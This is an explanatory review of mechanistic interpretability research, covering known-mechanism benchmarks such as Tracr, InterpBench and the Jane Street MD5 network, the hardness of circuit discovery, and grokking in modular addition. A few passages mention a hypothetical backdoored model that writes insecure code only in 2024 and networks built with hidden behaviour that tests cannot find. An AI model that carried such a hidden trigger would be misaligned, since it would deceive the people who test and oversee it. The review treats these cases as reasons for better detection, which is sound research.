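Subutai, in a forum post also titled *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, welcomed the experiment but thought it had long been obvious that the methods were inadequate, and complained that Jonas and Kording didn't really know what to do instead. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that someone could describe a chip one module at a time and then combine the descriptions, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has a hierarchy like a chip's. If this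 is right, the brain may be harder to understand than the test suggests.

A fairer objection is that no good investigator would apply standard methods to three fixed games without following up the findings, as Jonas and Kording did. They themselves call this a "naïve use" of the methods. They think they would have learned more if they had controlled the code, for instance by making the chip repeat a single operation, or if they had known that processors contain adders and looked for one. Interpretability researchers can easily set up tests like the first, because they choose a network's inputs. Looking for known components is harder, because nobody has a list of those a trained network is likely to contain.

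### A simulated fish

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tested whether an automated search could find the right mechanism in a simulated zebrafish larva. Like real larvae, the simulated one watches moving stripes and turns to swim along with them. The researchers, at Google, knew every equation in its visual circuit, which they represented with 36 units. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write programs to predict the units' activity, and a search procedure repeatedly refined the most accurate programs.

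The best program was almost ten times as accurate as standard forecasting methods on the kinds of motion it had trained on, but its predictions became much worse when the fish saw a pattern of motion that the researchers had left out of the program's training. An analysis of the program showed why. In the fish, one group of units gets its signals from an earlier group that processes what the eyes see. The program made little use of those signals and relied instead on connections within the later group, which the fish does not have. It used memory of recent activity in place of visual input, which worked as long as the stimuli were familiar.

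The researchers then gave the search the circuit's wiring diagram, which listed the connections but not their strengths or signs (whether they excited or inhibited). The best program from this second search recovered the signs and the relative strengths. Its error in describing how units affect each other was less than a thirtieth of the first program's, and it performed much better on the unfamiliar motion.

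A wrong model can even predict better than the right one. When Lueckmann and colleagues gave the fish's true equations past activity but no visual input, the equations predicted worse than a forecast that activity would stay at its recent average. This happened because activity in the real circuit dies away without input, while the recent average still reflects the effects of earlier input.

The second search is encouraging for biologists who have a wiring diagram without connection strengths, as they do for the worm *C. elegans*. But the simulation is far simpler than a real brain, the researchers could observe everything in it, and their hints also described how the circuit was organised. Interpretability researchers already know the strength of every connection, but they usually lack the division into meaningful units that the search was given. The more useful lesson for them is that an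 explanation that predicts a network's behaviour on familiar inputs still needs testing on inputs unlike those used to find it.

### Networks compiled from programs

Researchers can also make neural networks whose workings they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) notes that methods for understanding networks are usually developed without testing them on such networks, and compares this to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. The paper's tool, also called Tracr, compiles short programs into transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and layers that process each position separately.

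One of their programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. For the letters x, a, c, x, the right answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr turns the marking step into a layer that works on each position separately, and the averaging step into an attention layer that gives equal weight to every position so far. It also gives each variable its own place in the network's working memory, so a researcher can read the marks from one number and the running fraction from another.

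Compiled networks are unusually easy to decode. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained an AI model to turn the weights of these networks back into programs. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote did the same thing as the originals.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the working memory into fewer dimensions, which forces some variables to share space. A compressed network that sorts numbers still got almost every answer right, but its internal values no longer matched the original's. The original program represented each number's sorted position with a separate slot for every possible position, whereas the compressed network seemed to use a single quantity. The program was no longer an exact description of the network, even though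 the researchers had tried to preserve the computation by penalising differences from the original at every layer.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) kept the description accurate while making the weights look more natural. They trained 86 small transformers, nearly all based on Tracr programs, and assigned each variable in the program to a part of the network. During training, they ran the network on one input but replaced one part's activations with those from a second input. The network had to give the answer that the program would give if the matching variable were swapped in the same way. They also swapped the activations of parts that had no role in the program, and penalised the network if its answer changed. Without this penalty, the parts that were meant to be idle did some of the computation.

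The team used 16 of these networks to compare five automatic methods of finding circuits. One method, ACDC, tests connections by intervening on them. In an earlier comparison on circuits that people had worked out by hand, ACDC had seemed about as good as another method, Subnetwork Probing. On the networks with known circuits, ACDC was clearly better. A third method estimates each connection's importance instead of testing it. A simple version of this method did poorly, but a more careful version did about as well as ACDC. The earlier comparison may have missed ACDC's advantage over Subnetwork Probing because circuits worked out by hand can be incomplete or wrong.

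But the benchmark may also have been unfair to some methods. Subnetwork Probing and the simple estimation method both rely on gradients, which measure how much a tiny change inside the network would affect its output. Gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the team had trained them until they passed every swap test. A method could fail here and still work on an ordinary network, so Gupta and colleagues go too far when they write that methods that can't find accurate circuits in their benchmark won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

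Success on these tests is also limited evidence. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks a "minimum bar", because a method might exploit the networks' tidiness. Gupta and colleagues' networks are less tidy, but each carries out a single small algorithm, so they can't show whether a method would work on thousands of features in superposition. Researchers have also tried trained networks. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes how a team recovered the secret rule used to label a small network's training data. That rule describes what the network learned to do, but how the network does it wasn't known in advance.

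### What the Jane Street puzzle adds

Jane Street built a puzzle network that turned out to compute the hash function MD5. It was a harder test than most compiled networks because its makers wanted it to resist analysis. It had about 2,500 layers of weights, and they built it so that solvers couldn't start with a nonzero output and work backwards to the input, as they might with a trained network.

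Some of it was readable all the same. All the weights were whole numbers, so Alex, the student whose solution Jane Street published, could tell immediately that nobody had trained it. The comparison in the last two layers works one byte at a time. For a byte v and its target t, the network calculates

R(v − t − 1) − 2R(v − t) + R(v − t + 1)

where R turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. If v = t, this is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v is smaller than t, all three terms are zero, and if v is larger by d, the total is (d − 1) − 2d + (d + 1) = 0. The network then added up the 16 results and subtracted 15, so it gave a positive output only when every byte matched.

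Alex couldn't read the rest so directly. When the first search for a matching input failed, Alex worked out the largest value each neuron could take and gave the problem to a program that solves logic puzzles. In a day, the program reduced 200,000 yes-or-no variables to 20,000, but it could get no further. Alex arrived at hash functions by reasoning that the puzzle's makers must have wanted it to be solvable by thought but not by search.

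Once Alex suspected MD5, the details became much easier to find. Alex ran an ordinary MD5 program, recorded the successive values of each variable, and searched the network's 32 repeated blocks for neurons with the same values. Alex could then trace the network's bug to its first seven layers, which compute the input's length. MD5 stores this length, measured in bits, as a row of bytes, each of which can hold at most 255. A length of 384 should become 128 and 1, meaning 128 + 1 × 256, but the network put the whole 384 in the first position.

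Jane Street's staff had designed the network themselves, but they didn't know about the bug until Alex, an outsider with only the weights, reported it. This is good evidence that detailed reverse engineering can work on a large network and even find mistakes its designers missed. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, because the decisive step relied on there being a designer with a purpose and on the algorithm already having a name. An investigator studying a new algorithm learned in training would have no list of candidates to try.

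### Several explanations that pass the same tests

All these tests assume that there is one right answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that the field's own standards don't pick out a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR (1 when exactly one input is 1). The network had two layers of three neurons between its inputs and its output, which made it small enough for the researchers to check all its possible circuits.

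They first looked for circuits that could do the task alone, then for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in all. Next, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping activations had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

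A network can compute XOR in different ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Looking at a single neuron may not settle which method the network uses, because the neuron can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a neuron's value is 0.5 times the first input plus 0.4 times the second, which gives 0, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.9. If we count anything above 0.2 as "yes", the neuron detects that at least one input is 1. With a threshold of 0.45, it detects that the first input is 1, and with a threshold of 0.7, it detects that both are. Nothing about the neuron itself favours one threshold, so the choice depends on how later neurons use its value, and those neurons may also be open to several interpretations.

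The totals probably overstate the disagreement. The method counts two circuits separately even if they differ by only one unimportant connection, and a task with four possible inputs provides few tests of an explanation. Networks that learned several logic gates at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that fewer explanations fit a network that does more.

On the other hand, larger networks had many more explanations. The typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the two middle layers grew from two neurons each to five, and no network had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in just its last few layers. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't settle which one to accept, and they doubt that researchers should reject an entirely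 different explanation just because it involves one more neuron.

Some philosophers think researchers shouldn't have expected a single answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that biologists can describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and that none of these is the one true description. In their view, researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. This argument is good when two explanations describe a network at different levels, but it is less convincing here because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level.

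Even rival explanations at the same level can be harmless if they make the same predictions. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. Rival explanations become a problem when they disagree about a case that nobody has tested. Suppose two accounts of a language model both pass every test on prompts from 2023, but only one implies that the model will write insecure code in 2024. The test results would give a researcher no good reason to prefer either account.

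Researchers may be able to rule out some rival explanations with stricter tests. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Using Gupta and colleagues' technique, they made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. They then measured how easily the internal activations of one network could be converted into those of another. On their scale, where 1 means that the comparison doesn't distinguish two algorithms, different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting and a counting algorithm scored 0.01. So the activations contained evidence about the algorithm that the answers alone did not. But the method shows only whether two networks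 work in the same way, and someone still has to find out how they work.

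## Mathematical arguments for and against a readable description

Tests on known machines can show that today's methods fail, but somebody may invent better ones. Mathematical arguments can cover every possible method. Some concern how long it would take to find a readable description of a network, and others concern whether a trained network has a short description at all.

### The cost of finding a circuit

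GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI that interpretability researchers often study, has 12 attention layers, each with 12 components called heads. Suppose a researcher wants to find the smallest group of heads that can do a given task without the others. The 144 heads form 2^144 possible groups, or about 2 × 10^43, far too many to try one by one.

A problem with a huge number of candidate solutions can still be easy. There are more than 10^249 ways to order a list of 144 names, yet a computer can alphabetise the list in a fraction of a second, because each comparison of two names rules out a large share of the possible orders. The difficulty of finding circuits therefore depends on whether the search has a similar shortcut.

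Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves every case of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. For n = 144, n³ is about three million. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also yield a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. These include many scheduling, packing and routing problems for which people have sought fast methods for decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, and the results below depend on that belief.

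Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard. Their theorem covers multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made entirely of layers of simple neurons. The problem is hard whether the circuit has to match the network on every input or on only one.

Adolfi and colleagues proved this by taking a problem known to be hard, finding k people in a crowd who all know each other, and turning it into a question about circuits. They build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more for the input and output. They set the weights so that the network has a working circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons only if such a group exists. For k = 3, the circuit has three neurons for people, three for pairs, and two for the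 input and output, or eight in total. Three pairs that don't form a triangle involve at least four people, so a circuit based on them would need at least nine neurons. Searching for a group of three is easy even in a large crowd, but the search becomes infeasible when k is large too. Anyone with a fast way to find the smallest circuit could use it to find these groups.

Many researchers would accept a circuit that is slightly too large, but Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of approximation. Suppose a fast method always found a circuit with at most ten neurons more than necessary. Someone could then run it on a larger network made by joining eleven copies of the hard part of the original. The method could include at most ten unnecessary neurons in total, so it would find the smallest circuit exactly in at least one of the copies. They also proved that no fast method can get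 within whatever percentage of the smallest size the user chooses. They ruled out methods that are fast but occasionally wrong, and methods that are always right but occasionally slow.

These proofs leave open whether a fast method could always find a circuit at most, say, twice the smallest size. For a different model of neural circuits, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) rules out even a looser approximation, where the permitted excess grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

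### Which questions are hard

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined many more questions about multi-layer perceptrons. Some of their results are:

| What the researcher wants | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit below a certain size that can do the task alone | NP-hard | Probably harder still |
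| A small set of neurons whose ablation changes the answer | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that produces another input's answer when given that input's activations | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Proof that the answer survives the loss of any few neurons from a chosen set | Hard in general, feasible if the set is small | Feasible if the set and the number of input neurons are both small |
| Neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another | Feasible | Unknown |
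| A working circuit with at least one neuron that it can't do without | Feasible | Unknown |

The hard questions remain hard even for shallow networks. Having every weight and activation doesn't make them easy either, since the proofs already assume this access. This qualifies Potts's view that networks should be easier to understand than organisms. Researchers with full access can run any experiment, but they still have to work out which of an enormous number to run.

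A researcher can check a proposed circuit on one input by running the circuit and the network and comparing the results. To check it on every input, they have to show that no input produces a mismatch, which is itself a hard search problem. A circuit can therefore pass every test on a dataset and fail on other inputs. For given inputs, researchers can also translate the search into a logic problem and use solvers that often work well, although such a solver made only limited progress on Jane Street's network.

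Adolfi and colleagues also proved that counting a network's working circuits is intractable. Méloux and colleagues could find all 85 perfect circuits in their XOR network only because the network was tiny. In a large network, a researcher who finds one circuit usually has no way to know how many others would work equally well.

The feasible question at the bottom of the table is easy to answer. The whole network works, but if we remove its components one at a time in a fixed order, at some point the remainder stops working. To find such a point, we test the remainder after half the components have been removed. If it still works, we search the later removals, and otherwise the earlier ones, halving the range each time. For 144 components, about eight tests are enough to find a working circuit and a component that breaks it when removed.

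But such a circuit may contain a lot of useless material. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = x₁
- v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

The network combines all six with XOR. Since anything XORed with itself gives 0, v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, so the output is x₂. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} works, but it fails if v₁ is removed, so it meets the standard in the table even though four of its five components are unnecessary. A stricter researcher might require that removing any single component breaks the circuit. {v₁, v₂, v₃} passes that test, but only because the test doesn't involve removing v₂ and v₃ together. {v₂, v₄} passes even if the researcher may remove several components at once, but the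 smallest circuit is v₁ alone.

The circuit {v₂, v₄} suggests that the network computes x₂ by comparing x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂, while {v₁} suggests that it simply copies x₂. A researcher who stopped at {v₂, v₄} could miss the simpler explanation, even though that circuit has no unnecessary parts.

ACDC, one of the methods that Gupta and colleagues tested on networks with known circuits, removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the network's behaviour hardly suffers. Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC sometimes gives interesting results because it is good at finding circuits with one indispensable part. Since it runs quickly, it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits in general.

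### Why hard problems can have easy cases

NP-hardness means that no fast method works on *every* network, including those built to encode a difficult puzzle, but a fast method may still work on some. People can also deliberately build networks with hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find, if standard cryptographic assumptions are correct. But a trained network need not resemble either kind.

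Ordinary programs are subject to an even stronger limit. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that no method can correctly answer a given question about what a program does for every program, unless the answer is always the same. Suppose a method could tell whether any program ever prints "hello". Given any program P that prints nothing, someone could write a new program that runs P and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" only if P finishes, so the method would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no method can do this for every program.

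The reference page *Rice's Theorem* explains that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program is free of bugs, but a procedure may still settle the question for a large class of programs. Anyone can see, for instance, that a one-line program to print "hello" prints "hello". The theorem applies to the kernel's code too, but the maintainers can still trace most crashes. Similarly, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model behaves as intended, but it also describes an unlimited number of models for which people can prove this, because the models are built from suitable parts.

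*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) applies Rice's theorem to reverse engineering. It starts from Lazebnik's idea that people understand a system if they can fix it, and requires a reverse engineer to find a smallest set of changes that would give a circuit some desired behaviour, without trying every possibility. Under certain assumptions, no method can do this for every circuit, but this doesn't rule out doing it for particular circuits.

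Rice's theorem doesn't apply to one pass through a network, because the pass always ends after a fixed number of steps. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) explains that checking whether a network without loops has a given property on all its inputs is NP-hard, whereas no general method exists for checking systems that can run any program. A chatbot that can write notes and reread them without limit is closer to a system that can run any program. Agarwal also argues that any feasible check that never wrongly approves a system will fail to approve some good ones. Developers could still use such a check if they were willing to reject every model that failed it.

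Training shows that a worst-case result may predict little about what is possible in practice. According to *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023), finding the best weights is NP-hard even for a network with two layers and a fixed number of inputs. Developers still succeed in training far larger networks, partly because they can accept any weights that work well. Interpretability researchers have less freedom, because they have to explain the particular network they are given. But they don't need to find the smallest circuit, just as people can understand an operating system without finding the smallest set of functions that can open a file.

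Adolfi and colleagues agree that their results "should not paralyze" the field, and accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the hard questions easier. They think the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods give mixed results. But those mixed results are weak evidence if Bushnaq is right that neurons are the wrong units, because a circuit search that chooses among neurons would then do badly no matter how orderly the network was.

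Where researchers know a system's structure, they can sometimes use it to answer a question that is hard in general. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied a program that recognises digits from images divided into 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to determine all the program's answers. To check whether 11 are enough for every possible image, one could compare the answers on all 4^16 images, about 4.3 billion. But the program is a decision tree, and each branch covers a range of images that get the same answer. Simas compared the branches instead and found that 15 blocks are needed to determine the answer for every possible image. Most neural networks don't have such a convenient structure, but a good decomposition of a network could provide similar help.

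Hadad and colleagues obtained partial guarantees for actual neural networks. They connected an image-recognition network and a candidate circuit to the same input, then used a program called a verifier to prove that the two outputs stay close for all of the infinitely many images within a small distance of a few chosen ones. Circuits found by testing samples could stop matching the network after tiny changes to an image. The proofs don't cover images farther away, and the networks were much smaller than a language model. Researchers can therefore sometimes solve real cases of a hard problem, but not yet at the scale that matters most.

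### Whether knowledge of the world can be compressed

Even an unlimited search would fail if no readable description existed. One way to investigate whether one exists is to ask how short a description could be.

A string of a million binary digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has a very short description, "write 01 half a million times". A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. There are 2^n strings of n digits but fewer than 2^(n−10) descriptions that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a description. Most strings are therefore incompressible, and any compressible string must have some pattern.

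Lillicrap and Kording argue that a competent network resembles the coin tosses more than the alternating string, because much of the information it stores consists of separate facts about the world. They cite estimates that people recognise about 30,000 categories of object and know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. When they wrote in 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on a standard set of photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could understand even the compressed versions.

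They also consider whether networks might have useful summaries, as gases do. Temperature and pressure are enough for many predictions about a gas, even though nobody can list the motion of every atom. But they argue that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime of experience. A summary might predict eye movements, for example, but it could not perform the brain's harder tasks because it would lack the information they require.

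This is a good argument against a short full account of a network that knows a great deal, but a weaker one against a readable account. A telephone directory, for example, is almost incompressible, yet anyone can use it. Lillicrap and Kording treat compactness as necessary for understanding "at least so far", but the kernel's developers collectively understand 43 million lines of code by dividing up the work. Lillicrap and Kording also accept that people may one day understand such networks, and suggest that anyone who thinks it impossible should look for a proof.

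### What success on new data implies

Bushnaq's case for optimism starts from the fact that networks give good answers on data they weren't trained on. In the debate with Segerie, Bushnaq argued that a network with more weights than training examples could not do this unless it was simpler than one would expect from its number of weights.

Counting the possible rules shows why a simple rule that fits the examples is likely to work on new data. Twenty binary digits can encode about a million rules. A wrong rule that is right half the time has a 1 in 2^40 chance of fitting 40 independent yes-or-no examples. The chance that any of the million wrong rules fits all 40 is therefore at most 2^20/2^40, or about one in a million, so a rule that short that does fit is probably a good one. With 60 digits, about a million bad rules would fit by luck, so a good fit would be very little evidence that a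 rule is good.

Bushnaq compares GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, to a polynomial (a sum of powers of x) with the same number. The polynomial could fit its training data perfectly but would do terribly on new data, because it would amount to a huge table of stored answers. GPT-3 handles new text, so Bushnaq concludes that it must contain algorithms with short descriptions.

The count of rules shows that simple rules that fit the training data tend to work on new data, but it doesn't by itself prove that a network that works on new data is simple. A network could be mostly simple and still contain complicated parts that affect only rare inputs. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, more than it has parameters, so the number of examples alone doesn't imply that its description is shorter than its weights.

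Bushnaq therefore also relies on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that explains how a model can be simpler than its number of parameters. An older formula penalises a model with k parameters, fitted to n examples, by

(k/2) log n

It assumes that every setting of the parameters gives a different function, which is false of neural networks. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by b and then by a. If the right answer is always six times the input, the network is correct whenever ab = 6, such as when a = 2 and b = 3, or when a = 1 and b = 6. The correct settings form a curve, and every point on it gives the same function. The network has two parameters, but the data determine only their product, so its effective parameter count is one. In Bushnaq's terms, a solution that lies on a line has one parameter fewer than it seems to, and a solution that lies on a plane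 has two fewer. Large networks have a lot of this freedom. For instance, doubling the weights and constant going into a typical neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

Singular learning theory replaces k/2 in the penalty with a number λ, called the learning coefficient, so the effective parameter count is 2λ. This number also depends on how flat the error is around a solution. Suppose a network has one parameter, w. If its error is w², the error stays below 0.0001 while w is within 0.01 of zero. If its error is w⁴, w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero. The width of this range is proportional to the permitted error raised to the power 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. These powers are the values of λ, so the effective parameter count is 1 for w² and 1/2 for w⁴.

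A reply under the transcript explains why this might favour simple networks. Solutions with a low effective count cover more of the possible weight settings, so training is more likely to end at one of them. However, Simon, Kunin and colleagues write in a 2026 paper on the theory of deep learning that researchers widely believe in a bias towards simple functions but have described it precisely only in highly specific settings. They also list how to measure simplicity as an open question.

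### Whether a shorter description would be readable

Segerie called Bushnaq's argument probably one of the best for interpretability he had ever heard, but objected that people may not be able to understand a description just because it is short. The MD5 hash function has a short description, yet people still can't work out which input leads to a given output. Bushnaq acknowledged that he was making a "leap of faith" in supposing that the simpler description would also look like a step-by-step algorithm.

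Segerie also objected that some knowledge has no short form. Good chess players memorise what to do in certain endgames, and a chess program may do the same. Bushnaq agreed that GPT-3 must store many facts, such as the name of Tom Cruise's mother, but thought this part would be relatively easy to understand because it works like a database. The hard part is the algorithm that selects which fact to look up and what to do with it. This is a good reply to Lillicrap and Kording if the facts and the algorithm are separate. If a network uses the same weights for both, researchers would have to separate the two first.

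A commenter on the debate argued that even if a network's effective parameter count fell from a trillion to a hundred million, a person could not comprehend the remainder. A hundred million is a little more than twice the number of lines in the Linux kernel, so a large group might be able to understand the parameters if they were divided into named, separate parts. Understanding them as a bare list of numbers would be hopeless, given that nobody could understand the compressed image networks with 100,000. The commenter added that developers can reduce the count further by penalising complexity during training. That might produce a more readable network, but it wouldn't explain the networks that people already use.

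Both sides would settle the question with nearly the same test. Bushnaq would accept that people understand a language model's algorithms when they can write a Python program that does a decent job without any training. Lillicrap and Kording say a useful description would let people write code for image recognition or Go directly.

### The conjecture that people can understand what networks learn

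Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to state the missing step explicitly in their Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They equate structure in a system with compressibility. For example, a record of a pendulum's position can run to any length, but an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce it. They expect networks that generalise to have learned such structure from the world, though they accept that networks may also memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. They also point out that compression isn't enough for understanding, since a compressed computer file is no easier to read than the original.

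They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. The conjecture allows for networks to use concepts that are new to people, as long as people could learn them from a good explanation, as students learn calculus. Its strong form is false only if some important concepts would remain incomprehensible however much time, memory and help people had.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that perhaps any mind above some threshold can understand any other mind of the same class, just as any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. They leave it to others to define the class and prove the claim. A weakness of the comparison is that imitation does not require understanding. A person could in principle do all of GPT-3's arithmetic with pencil and paper. At one multiplication per second, they would need more than 5,000 years to produce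 one word, and they might still not know why the result was that word.

They think the field needs at least the weak form of the conjecture, which covers most of what matters, because no method of explanation can succeed if most of what a network does is beyond human understanding. A convincing argument against it should lead researchers to consider working on something else. The field's need for the conjecture is a reason to test it, but isn't evidence that it's true. Some work also doesn't depend on it. Even if most of a network were incomprehensible, researchers might still find the cause of a particular mistake, as Transluce did when it studied why a model treated 9.11 as bigger than 9.9.

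Even if the conjecture is true, people may need different methods for different networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think no single algorithm could feasibly find the best explanation of every model for every purpose. This fits the complexity results, and it means researchers have to start with some assumptions about how networks are organised.

### A theory of training

Lillicrap and Kording recommended studying how networks learn instead of what they have learned, because the rules of learning fit on a few pages. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging. They call it learning mechanics and want it to play the role of physics in the study of neural networks, with mechanistic interpretability playing the role of biology.

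They point to simple networks whose training people can describe exactly, such as the network with two weights, a and b. If training moves in very small steps, a changes at each moment in proportion to b times the remaining error, and b changes in proportion to a times the same error. As a result, a² and b² grow at the same rate, so a² − b² never changes. If the network starts at a = 2 and b = 1, it has to finish where a² − b² = 3 and ab = 6, at about a = 2.77 and b = 2.16. Infinitely many settings would give the right answers, but the theory predicts which of them training will reach.

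Nobody can do this for a language model, but theorists have had practical successes with large networks. Developers must choose a learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and the best value usually falls as a network gets wider. Theorists worked out how to scale the network's settings so that the best value stays nearly constant. Developers can now find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

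Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that networks with different designs and training data form similar internal representations, and that the similarity grows as models improve. If so, what researchers learn about one network could apply to others, as it does between species in biology. Simon and colleagues caution that the result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

The theory would mostly predict averages and other broad statistics, and Simon and colleagues say it would be too low-level to explain what a network's parts mean. They expect it to help interpretability researchers by showing when their assumptions hold, for example that features are directions in the activations or that only a few features are active at once. One question they hope to see answered within a decade is whether training minimises some measure of complexity, and whether this produces the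 features and circuits that researchers find. If it does, that would supply much of what Bushnaq's argument lacks and give a reason to expect trained networks to differ from the worst cases in the hardness proofs. Researchers would still have to examine a particular model to learn whether it writes insecure code in 2024, just as biologists who accept evolution still have to find out what each gene does.

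## Attempts to explain small networks completely

The hardness proofs cover every possible network, so they reveal little about a typical trained one. Small networks trained on simple tasks are a more direct test. They store no facts about the world, people can look at all their weights, and for some tasks a computer can try every possible input. If researchers can't fully explain a network like this, they are a long way from fully explaining a language model.

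### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2, because six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The team trained the network on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but failed on the rest, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too.

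The team worked out how the network did this. It places each number n on a circle, at an angle of 2πkn/113, and records the cosine and sine of that angle. The whole number k is called the frequency. The network then combines the positions of a and b using standard identities from trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

This gives the position of a + b. A full turn leads back to the same point, so multiples of 113 drop out automatically. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score of

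cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

The network needs more than one circle to pick out the right answer reliably. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by eight is almost a full turn away from the right one (14 × 8 = 112), so it scores 0.998. The network uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, its total is about 1.4, while the right answer gets 5.

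Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. The network produces 113 scores for each pair, or more than 1.4 million in all, and a formula with five adjustable numbers explains 95% of their variation. The network did no better than chance when the team removed the five frequencies, but it improved slightly when they removed all the others. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's also reduced the error, which suggests that much of what the formula left out was noise.

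Knowing the algorithm also let the team track its five frequencies during training. They found that the circuit had formed gradually, well before the network's performance on new pairs jumped. The jump came as training removed the memorised answers.

### A different algorithm for the same task

Nanda and colleagues described their network as fully reverse-engineered, and other researchers soon checked whether similar networks work the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. A standard one-layer transformer used the method Nanda's team had found, which Zhong's team called the Clock. But when they fixed the network's attention so it didn't vary with the input, it learned a method nobody had described before, which they called the Pizza.

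A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, 2 and 4 add up to 6, as do 1 and 5, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 3. The pair 9 and 9 also adds up to 6, because 18 wraps around to 6, but its midpoint is at 9, directly opposite 3. Every pair that adds up to 6 has its midpoint on the line through 3 and 9, and each other sum has its own line. To find the sum, the network only has to compute which line the midpoint is on.

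This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, where all the lines cross, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network therefore uses several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

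Small differences in design can therefore change which algorithm a network learns. The Clock multiplies one input by another, which attention makes easy, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza at once, and others used neither method.

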